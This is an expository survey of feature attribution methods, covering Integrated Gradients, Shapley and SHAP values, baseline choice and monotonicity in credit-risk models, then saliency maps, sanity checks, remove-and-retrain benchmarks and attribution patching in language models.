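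Integrated Gradients needs a curve without jumps. The earlier lending model uses thresholds on an outside credit estimate, so its score jumps at the thresholds and its slope is zero almost everywhere. An estimate of 33 adds 2.893 points relative to a baseline of 90. The Shapley value is 2.893, but Integrated Gradients gives 0, which doesn't match the difference in scores. Integrated Gradients is unsuitable for ordinary decision trees for the same reason.

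SHAP, the method used for the XGBoost ranking of the Taiwan inputs, averages the output over many values of the inputs that the analyst hasn't switched yet, whereas the baseline Shapley value sets them to one baseline. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, distinguish two ways to do this averaging. An interventional calculation draws the unswitched inputs without regard to the switched ones, while an observational calculation draws them from their distribution given the switched ones.

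Interventional SHAP is the average of the baseline Shapley values over many baselines. In an additive model, it equals f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j. This difference is the centred curve that neural additive models already plot. Suppose that, on average, late payments add 0.3 to the log-odds and credit applications add 0.6. The applicant above then gets 1.7 for late payments and −0.1 for credit applications. One application now counts in the applicant's favour because most people have made more.

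Observational SHAP doesn't follow this rule when inputs are related. If a model uses only the debt reported by one credit bureau, and a second bureau always reports the same figure, observational SHAP splits the attribution equally between the two inputs, although the model ignores the second. Interventional SHAP gives the second input 0, so it seems the better choice for showing what the model used.

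SHAP values also depend on whether they are calculated on log-odds or probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the missing inputs are equally likely to make the log-odds 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The two SHAP calculations therefore start from different averages, and converting the results afterwards doesn't make them agree.

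### How interactions divide the two methods

On the probability scale, even an additive model has interactions, because the effect of one input depends on how risky the applicant already is. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs at once. In the worked example, the probability rises from 4.7% to 32.1% over the first half of the line. Late payments add eight times as much to the log-odds as credit applications over that half, so Integrated Gradients attributes eight-ninths of the rise, or 0.243, to late payments. The late-payment curve is flat over the second half, so the further rise of 0.057 goes entirely to applications.

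The Shapley value averages an input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be switched, one at a time. Switching late payments first raises the probability by 0.222, and switching them second raises it by 0.302, so their Shapley value is 0.262. Both methods divide the same total of 0.330, but they assign different shares of it to the single credit application.

Not every interaction separates them. For a product b × x_1 × x_2, Nair and colleagues derive the Shapley attribution

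b × (x_1 − x'_1) × (x_2 + x'_2)/2

for the first input, and Integrated Gradients gives the same formula. The two therefore agree for a logistic regression with added products of two inputs. They differ for a term such as x_1² × x_2 with a baseline of zero, where Integrated Gradients gives x_1 two-thirds of the total and the Shapley value gives it half.

Shapley values also require the model's output for combinations of feature values that may not exist. Nair and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated card data for 50,000 customers, using a neural network whose predicted risk has to rise with late payments and credit inquiries. The reference applicant has a 1.6% probability of default, and the cut-off for refusal is 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 85.8%, with four accounts at least 30 days late in the past year and two accounts 60 days late in the past six months. The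 Shapley calculation includes a version of this person with the two recent delays but no late accounts during the year, which is impossible.

Group Shapley values reduce the problem by switching related inputs together. The table compares the sum of the individual Shapley values in each group with the group's own Shapley value, both in log-odds.

| Group | Separate values, added up | Value when switched together |
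|---|---|---|
| Late accounts and amount past due | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Length of credit history | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 | 0 |

The totals agree apart from rounding, but the attribution to credit history rises by 0.22 even though that input is in a group of its own. Grouping the other inputs changes which combinations the calculation uses and how much weight each gets. In an additive model the two columns would be identical.

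The straight line in Integrated Gradients passes through fewer absurd profiles. Halfway along it, for example, this applicant would have two accounts 30 days late and one 60 days late. But the line also passes through points with 1.3 late accounts, where repayment data do not constrain the network.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Exact Shapley values for m inputs need 2^m model outputs, which is about 1,000 for the ten inputs here and 8.4 million for the 23 in the Taiwan data. Nair and colleagues consider up to about 20 inputs manageable. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradients, regardless of the number of inputs.

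### What would change the score, and what made it differ

The gradient shows which inputs would change the score if they changed now. For the worked applicant, reducing late payments from four to three, or even two, would not change the score. The attributions show how much each input contributed to the difference between this score and the baseline's. Late payments account for 2 of the 2.5 units of difference.

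An applicant who saw only the gradient would wrongly conclude that late payments don't matter, while one who saw the attribution might divide 2 by four and mistakenly expect each late payment removed to lower the log-odds by 0.5. If the lender approves applicants with a probability of 12% or less, this person could qualify with one late payment and no recent applications, which gives a probability of 11.9%. The analyst has to score changed versions of the application to find this combination.

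Researchers often judge explanations by faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three standard criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error in using the explanation to predict how the score responds to changes in the inputs. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the inputs ranked most important by the explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs remain, so a smaller value is better.

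The evaluation criteria give conflicting results for the worked applicant. Credit applications have the largest gradient, and resetting them to the baseline lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Late payments have the largest attribution, and resetting them lowers the log-odds by 2, so the attributions score better on comprehensiveness. They also score better on sufficiency. But the gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing one late payment, while an attribution of 0.5 per late payment does not, so the gradient scores better on infidelity for small changes. For a change all the way to the baseline, the per-unit attributions exactly predict the fall of 2.5, while the gradient predicts only 0.5. Which method scores better on infidelity can therefore depend on the size of the change.

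Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. They also find that naming the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values, as Nair and colleagues do for refused applicants, always gives the same ranking as one correlation-based criterion, so a lender who uses this procedure is in effect using that criterion.

### Monotonicity in attributions

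If a model follows rules such as "more late payments never lower the risk", an explanation of its scores should arguably follow them too. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen tests Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values against four such requirements. The first comes from earlier work on cost sharing, and Chen proposed the other three.

- Demand individual monotonicity: if one input rises and the risk can only rise with it, that input's attribution must not fall.
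- Average individual monotonicity: such an input must not get a negative attribution when the applicant's values are all at or above the baseline's.
- Average weak pairwise monotonicity: if an applicant has equally many serious and mild delays, the serious ones must get at least as much attribution per unit above the baseline.
- Average strong pairwise monotonicity: the same must hold when the two counts differ.

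Each pairwise requirement applies only if the model itself has the corresponding kind of pairwise monotonicity.

| Requirement | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Demand individual | Fails | Holds |
| Average individual | Holds | Holds |
| Average weak pairwise | Holds with equal baseline counts | Holds with equal baseline counts |
| Average strong pairwise | Holds | Fails |

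The proofs are short. A Shapley value averages the changes from switching x_j in different settings. If x_j rises by one more unit and the risk can only rise with it, each of those changes stays the same or grows, so their average can't fall. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this property because raising x_j moves the whole line to different combinations of inputs. Chen's counterexample is

f = x1 x2 / (x1 + x2)

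with a baseline of (0, 0). Going from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises the output from 0.50 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients attribution of x1 falls from 0.25 to 0.19. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

Integrated Gradients meets the average individual requirement because an average of slopes that are never negative can't be negative. For Shapley values, it follows from applying the demand requirement, starting from an applicant who matches the baseline.

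Under weak pairwise monotonicity, if the serious and mild counts are equal at both ends of the line, they are equal everywhere on it. The slope for the serious count is therefore at least as large as the slope for the mild count at every point and on average. For Shapley values, Chen pairs each set of switched inputs with the set that swaps the serious and mild inputs, and the serious input has the larger change in every pair.

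The condition on the baseline is necessary even in an additive model. With

f = 4.5x1 − x1² + 4x2 − x2²

and both inputs between 0 and 2, the applicant (2, 2) gets attributions of 5 and 4 relative to (0, 0). Relative to (1, 0) they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit, and the more serious input now looks less important. The model hasn't changed, but the comparison leaves out the steep first unit of x1.

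Strong pairwise monotonicity requires the serious slope to be at least as large at every combination of inputs. It is therefore at least as large along any line, which proves the result for Integrated Gradients. For Shapley values, Chen uses

f = log(1 + 10x1 + 9x2)

for an applicant at (4, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). One more serious delay always adds more than one more mild delay, although each further delay of either kind adds less than the last.

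| | Serious delays (4) | Mild delay (1) | Per serious delay | Per mild delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The mild delay gets 2.3 when the analyst switches it first, because the curve is steep at the start, and 0.2 when the analyst switches it second. The four serious delays always share their amount, so each looks less damaging than the mild one. Integrated Gradients raises both counts together and divides every part of the rise in the ratio 40 to 9.

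Chen warns that such an explanation could lead a customer to believe that longer delays do less harm. This is a real risk if the explanation gives an effect per delay, but if it gives only the totals, both methods would still rank serious delays first.

Chen found the same violation in a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The model's three late-payment counts share one network and obey strong pairwise monotonicity. For a borrower with two delays of at least 90 days and one of 60 to 89 days, the Shapley value per delay was lower for the 90-day delays than for the shorter one, while Integrated Gradients ordered them correctly.

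### A late payment that lowered the predicted risk

Chen also trained a fully connected network on the same data, with one hidden layer of ten units and no monotonicity constraints. Its AUC is about 80%. One borrower has three delays of 90 days or more, one of 60 to 89 days and one of 30 to 59 days. Adding a second 30-to-59-day delay lowered the network's predicted probability of default by 0.015.

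The Shapley value for 30-to-59-day delays did not reveal the error, since it was positive before the change and rose after it. The Integrated Gradients attribution stayed positive but fell. This fall may suggest an error but does not prove one, because the attribution can also fall in a model that satisfies the rule.

The fault stayed hidden because of the weights in the Shapley formula. With nine inputs, the change in predicted risk when the other eight are at the borrower's actual values has a weight of only 1/9, so the drop of 0.015 subtracts about 0.0017 from the attribution. The other 8/9 of the weight goes to altered versions of the borrower, many of them without any 90-day delays, for whom another short delay may well raise the predicted risk.

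Comparing the two scores directly reveals the fault at once, and so does using the borrower's earlier record as the baseline, which Chen suggests for tracking changes over time. If only one input has changed since that record, both methods assign it the entire difference, here −0.015.

Integrated Gradients did detect a different fault in this network. It attributed less to each 90-day delay than to each 60-to-89-day delay. Because the method satisfies the strong pairwise requirement whenever the model does, this result proves that the network violates the requirement somewhere on the line. The Shapley values showed the same pattern, but they can do so even for a model that meets the requirement. Neither method can prove that a model meets it, because an average can have the right sign even if the sign is wrong in places.

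### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can change an explanation as much as the choice of method. The table shows attributions for the example applicant, who has four late payments and one credit application, relative to four baselines.

| Baseline: late payments, applications | Baseline's probability of default | Late payments | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.7% | 2 | 0.5 |
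| 1, 0 | 11.9% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 2 | 11.9% | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2, 0 | 26.9% | 0 | 0.5 |

Choosing a baseline by its risk doesn't determine whether a feature counts for or against the applicant. The second and third baselines have the same probability of default, but credit applications count against the applicant relative to one and in the applicant's favour relative to the other.

For images, researchers often use a black picture as the baseline. Modarres and colleagues looked for an equivalent in credit, using FICO's home-equity data and a small ReLU network. They found that varying the baseline could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's own profile. As baselines, they tried random values within each input's range, applicants near the 50% decision boundary, and the ten boundary applicants most similar to the applicant being explained. The standard deviation of the Integrated Gradients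 attributions fell from 0.002 with random baselines to 0.001 with either kind of boundary baseline.

Two natural choices for a neutral applicant did not have neutral predictions. The average applicant, with 16 years of credit history and one delinquency, had a 59% predicted chance of a bad outcome, and a new applicant with no credit history had a predicted chance of about 100%. Relative to the new applicant, every other applicant's attributions add up to zero or less, so for a refused applicant they mostly explain why that person scored better than the new applicant. An applicant on the boundary has a neutral prediction, but the researchers note that this applicant has no particular meaning in lending.

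Zero is also a questionable default baseline. Chen's all-zero baseline describes a borrower with no income. If predicted risk never rises with income, income can only lower an applicant's risk relative to this baseline, so even a very low income could never appear as a reason for refusal.

American lenders already have a convention. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), by McBurnett, Sembolini and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax, describes "points below maximum" as an industry standard. For each input in a logistic regression, the analyst takes the difference between the applicant's value and the best possible value, multiplies it by the weight and ranks the results. In log-odds of default, that is

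w_j × (x_j − x_j^best)

This is the additive identity with the best possible applicant as the baseline, which in the worked example means someone with no late payments and no credit applications. On a scorecard where 20 points double the odds, late payments lower the applicant's score by about 58 points and credit applications lower it by about 14.

Boardman, Alam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrated Gradients is a Nonlinear Generalization of the Industry Standard Approach* that Integrated Gradients extends this practice to neural networks and should become the standard there. The extension is valid, but baseline Shapley values reduce to the same formula in a logistic regression, so existing practice doesn't favour either method. Better reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients are that it takes less computation and satisfies strong pairwise monotonicity. Its failures on jumps and on demand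 monotonicity are reasons to prefer Shapley values.

The general axioms do not settle the matter either. Researchers have claimed that Integrated Gradients belongs to the only family of methods that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) re-examined this claim in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* and found that the functions covered by the supporting proofs differ from those to which analysts apply the method.

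The best possible applicant may not exist, and everyone falls short of a perfect record on something. Nair and colleagues consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable baselines than extreme values. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the lender would approve, which shows the smallest change sufficient for approval but differs for each applicant and depends on an estimated boundary. *Applications of Integrated Gradients in Credit Risk Modeling* (2022), from the same group as the industry-standard paper, argues that a baseline can be useful even if it carries information. A comparison with a deliberately chosen kind of applicant can have a clear meaning.

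Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group matters for refused applicants. They simulated credit records with a known true risk, fitted boosted trees and computed exact Shapley values for six groups of inputs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked the 50 most similar to the applicant according to the model.

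Switching between the two baselines changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true one, with the same baseline, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of baseline mattered more than the model's errors.

In one case, an applicant used 53% of a $30,809 card limit and had one account at least 90 days past due. Members of the random group also used 53% of their limits on average, and about half had a delinquency. Members of the similar group used 27% on average, but all of them had a delinquency.

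| Attribution in log-odds | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card debt and limits | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The researchers picked this case because its change was especially large, but both columns still correctly describe the same refusal. They can be useful together, since delinquency sets the applicant apart from typical successful applicants, and card use from successful applicants with a similar payment history.

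A lender comparing two applicants' explanations should use the same baseline for both. Suppose two people each have four late payments and one application, but the analyst uses the baseline (0, 0) for the first and (1, 0) for the second. Late payments then get an attribution of 2 for one person and 1 for the other, though their records are identical. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) proposes a common baseline to keep analysts from mistaking such a gap for discrimination. Its proof that the baseline cancels when the attributions are subtracted assumes roughly constant slopes. In an additive model the baseline cancels exactly, whatever the shape of the curves, because the difference between the two attributions for a feature is the difference in height between the applicants' points on f_j.

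### Recent comparisons on credit models

Studies that directly compare these methods on credit models have mostly looked at SHAP and LIME. In the 2018 study of FICO's data, Modarres and colleagues also included DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. They took the weights of a logistic regression as the correct answer. Integrated Gradients found all seven of the regression's top inputs, DeepLIFT six and LIME two. This is only moderate evidence in favour of the baseline methods, because the network was a separate model from the regression and may have relied on different inputs, even though both had an accuracy of 73%.

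*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on the same credit-risk ensemble. The two methods share eight of their top ten inputs but rank them differently. The rank correlation among these eight inputs is 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few inputs. LIME ranks home ownership first, while SHAP ranks it eleventh.

Some disagreement between LIME and SHAP follows from their definitions. LIME's slopes describe how the score changes near each applicant, while SHAP's attributions describe how each input contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and an average. An input with a steep slope that hardly varies between borrowers, such as past bankruptcy in the first example of a two-input model, can therefore rank high under LIME and low under SHAP.

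Other work has tested stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when it should stay the same. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) introduces a stability index and applies it to four types of tree model. On the German Credit data, it reports stability scores for LIME from 0.64 with LightGBM to 0.79 with a random forest. Across its datasets, it reports lower scores for LIME than for SHAP.

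SHAP can also perform poorly. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) finds average robustness below 0.50 for both SHAP and LIME on a neural network trained on FICO's home-equity data. It treats this level as highly unstable and therefore leaves both methods out of its main analysis. DeepLIFT scored considerably higher.

Part of the instability comes from random sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both explainers are random approximations, and uses 5,000 artificial cases for each LIME explanation. Exact baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't use random sampling. With nine inputs, as in Chen's model, the exact Shapley calculation takes 512 model outputs, fewer than LIME's sample.

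SHAP also depends on how the analyst represents categorical inputs. The two equivalent housing models from earlier add 0 and 0.5, or 1 and 1.5, for owners and tenants. When a tenant is compared with an owner, the first model gives the owner column 0 and the tenant column 0.5, while the second gives them −1 and 1.5. Both pairs sum to 0.5, so the analyst gets the same answer from both models by adding the signed attributions of all columns for one categorical input before ranking the inputs. Adding the columns' slopes does not give the same answer from both models.

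## Gradient-based attribution in image and language models

### A derivative for every pixel

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as an input and gives a score, or logit, to each class, such as "dog" or "bird". A saliency map shows how fast one class's score changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. In the notation of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, it is

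E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score. This is the same list of sensitivities that an analyst computes for one borrower, arranged as a picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and a single backward pass gives them all.

Researchers seldom average these slopes over a dataset, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40 and column 60 may show sky in one photograph and a bird's beak in the next, so its average slope would mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects. Averaging makes sense when an input has a fixed meaning, as "late payments" does for every borrower and as position does in some images. If a hospital prints a watermark in the same corner of every X-ray, a high average slope there could show that a classifier relies on the watermark instead of the disease.

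### Noise and saturation

A deep ReLU network is made up of a huge number of linear pieces, and its slopes jump where two pieces meet. Two images that look identical can therefore have different saliency maps, and the maps often look speckled. Slopes can also be close to zero for the most important evidence. This is called saturation, and it happens when the score for a class has levelled off, just as the earlier late-payment curve min(x1, 2) is flat for a borrower with four late payments.

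SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding small random numbers g_i to the image, computing the gradient for each of N noisy copies and averaging:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) × Σ_i E(x + g_i)

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of the line y = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over very many copies of x, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.05, gives 1.00. With 15 copies, the average is typically off by about 1.8.

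SmoothGrad gives the slope of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over nearby inputs. It does little to correct saturation unless the noise is large. For the borrower with four late payments, noise with a standard deviation of one payment moves only 2.3% of the noisy copies below two payments, so the average slope is 0.02. Multiplying the gradient by the input leaves a slope of exactly 0 unchanged, although Adebayo and colleagues write that this multiplication can address saturation.

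Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation. It starts with the output score and divides each unit's share, or relevance, among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε) ] × R_j

Here a_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is its weight in unit j of the layer above, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this is backpropagation with a modified gradient. The calculation uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input instead of the activation function's slope. For a tanh unit with an input of 3, the slope is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33, so a saturated unit still passes relevance down. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls the result a "discrete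 gradient", measured from a reference point of zero.

For ReLU units the ratio equals the slope, so in a ReLU network without constant terms, relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input. It also fails on the late-payment curve, which a ReLU network can represent as 2 − ReLU(2 − x1). At four late payments the ReLU unit outputs 0, so late payments get no relevance.

### Tests with random weights and shuffled labels

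Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. Researchers had often chosen saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down until every layer was random, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

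Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

The signed pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input lost all resemblance to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the bird in the picture was still recognisable in the attribution maps. When the baseline is black, both methods multiply by the pixel values, so a black pixel gets zero attribution from any network and the picture remains visible in the map.

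Later studies disagree about how much the test establishes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation also passes the test on these pictures, so the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that, among the methods it tests, all those that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. It also suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth, in which case some of the change in the maps is extra noise. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

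Both tests also apply to credit-scoring models. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it passes by definition. In an additive model, random weights change the slopes of the curves, which are the gradients. Gradient times input can mislead on tabular data as it does on images. If the inputs are unscaled, a monthly income of 5,000 gets a larger product than one late payment under almost any random weights.

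An analyst who runs the shuffled-label test on a small model should compare the slopes before rescaling them. An additive model with simple curves can't memorise shuffled defaults, so its curves become nearly flat. The sensitivity importances still add up to 100, which hides the flattening.

### Removing pixels and retraining

An attribution map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. Deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy is an unreliable check, because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained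 most of the useful information.

They therefore retrained after every deletion. For each method, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, then trained five new networks at each level. If a method finds the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall faster than after random deletion.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random deletion on any of three photograph datasets. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy of the image before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies.

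SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared slopes, as Horel and colleagues do, but over noisy copies of one image instead of over many borrowers. It equals the squared SmoothGrad value plus the VarGrad value, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly equal when positive and negative slopes cancel. Squaring the slopes without using noisy copies helped only slightly.

Some of this success may come from the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using a model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring a saliency map makes the deleted area more compact. It improved the map's benchmark result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it can't add information about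 the network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the same effect.

Retraining a small tabular model, additive or not, takes little compute, and columns have no neighbours, so they can't be blurred as image pixels can. Hooker and colleagues first checked their design on a linear model with 16 inputs, four of them informative. The worst possible ranking looked good when they deleted inputs without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until the deletions reached the four informative inputs, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

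In any retraining test, related inputs such as the six repayment statuses in the Taiwan data can compensate for one another, so accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A lender should also delete the same columns for every applicant, because if each applicant lost a different top-ranked input, the pattern of missing values could itself help the retrained model predict who will default.

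### Different gradients with the same predictions

Most classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns the logits z_i into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, e^(g(x)). But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

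Suppose a credit network has a logit of 2u for default and 0 for repayment, where u is utilisation, the share of the card limit in use. Adding 5a to both logits, where a is the number of card accounts, doesn't change the predicted probability of default, which still depends only on utilisation. But the default logit now has a slope of 5 for accounts and 2 for utilisation.

The difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds, is 2u either way. The problem therefore doesn't affect a scoring model with a single log-odds output, whether additive or fully connected. It doesn't affect slopes of probabilities either. The 2018 network of Horel and colleagues has two outputs, so the problem could affect its ranking if they took the slopes before the softmax step.

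Since logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that saliency maps look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also happen to describe how typical an image is of each class, so the gradient for "bird" shows which changes would make an image more bird-like. In their experiments, maps became clearer when training strengthened this accidental description and worse when training weakened it. A map may therefore show what birds look like without showing why the classifier chose "bird".

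### What an attribution can't determine

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an attribution can predict what happens when one input changes near its current value. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and in a model without interactions, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's own term.

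Suppose a user looks at such an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises with an input. Let the true positive rate be the lowest chance of answering "yes" for any model that rises, and the false positive rate the highest chance of answering "yes" for any model that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a flexible class of models,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

Tossing a coin makes the two rates equal, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

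The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and bends it farther away until the attribution takes any desired value. Two curves for utilisation show how this works:

f(u) = 2u

f(u) = 6u − 8u²

For an applicant who has used half the card's limit, both curves give an attribution of 1 relative to a baseline of an unused card. But their slopes at that point are 2 and −2, so using slightly more of the limit raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

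The theorem applies to additive models with flexible curves, as the example shows, but not to linear models, because every standard method recovers their weights. A monotonicity constraint would rule out the falling curve, but a user still couldn't use the attribution to distinguish a steep curve from one that is flat at the applicant's value. With an additive model, the user can look at the curve itself.

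The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, with ten inputs and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. An additive model needs far fewer runs, as with the earlier monotonicity checks.

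Since the theorem concerns the worst case, trained networks could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way the output would move and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, one of which was about credit approval. All the methods performed close to guessing on the three image datasets. So for small tabular networks, the warning applies more to baseline attributions than to slopes.

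### Gradients for words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is no halfway point between "loan" and "bank", so an analyst can't differentiate the model's output with respect to a token. But the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the output has a derivative with respect to each number. To get one score per token, analysts can take the length of the vector of these derivatives, or multiply each derivative by the corresponding embedding value and add up the products.

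The gradient also gives an estimate of what would happen if another token took this one's place. If e is the current embedding and e' is the replacement's,

change in output ≈ ∇f(e) · (e' − e)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The same reasoning applied earlier to a tenant who becomes an owner. The estimate for words can be poor because embeddings may be far apart, and the points between them usually correspond to no word.

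Like a pixel, a position in a text has no fixed meaning, since the fifth token may be a name in one text and a comma in another. But the network's internal parts stay the same across texts, so researchers can average their effects over many prompts.

### Attribution patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out what an internal part of a model does. The part might be an attention head, which moves information between tokens. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then copy the part's activation (the numbers it produces) from one run into the other and record how the output changes. They often measure the output as the difference between the logits of two possible answers, which avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret identified.

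Activation patching needs a separate run for every part and every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Here M is the output, a is the current activation and δ is the change in it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion used earlier for one applicant, applied inside the network. Researchers can always check the estimate by making the replacement and running the model, whereas a saliency map has no correct answer to compare it with.

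Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network. The next term in the Taylor expansion measures it:

correction = ½ × δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the earlier credit model with the term 2u², raising u from 0.5 to 0.9 has an estimated effect of 0.80 and a true effect of 1.12. The second derivative is 4, so the correction is ½ × 4 × 0.4² = 0.32, exactly the missing amount. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.4 here. A score near 0 suggests a good estimate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

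A correction that takes less compute uses only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. In three families of language models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. The simpler correction produced errors above 750%, which was worse than using no correction.

The full correction takes about three times as long as one backward pass. When the change in activation is large, Zhang and Wang divide it into K smaller steps, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, the method cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They recommend computing the fast estimates for all parts and correcting only the estimates with poor reliability scores.

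Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of parts, add the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and use the remaining measurements on the parts with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same time to measure only the parts with the largest estimates.

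The gains are larger over many prompts because the errors for a given part tend to be similar from one prompt to the next. When the task was to complete factual statements, corrections learned from calibration prompts cut the error in the parts' average effects by 75% to 79%. The researchers project that the benefit of these corrections outweighs the computation needed to learn them within a few thousand prompts.

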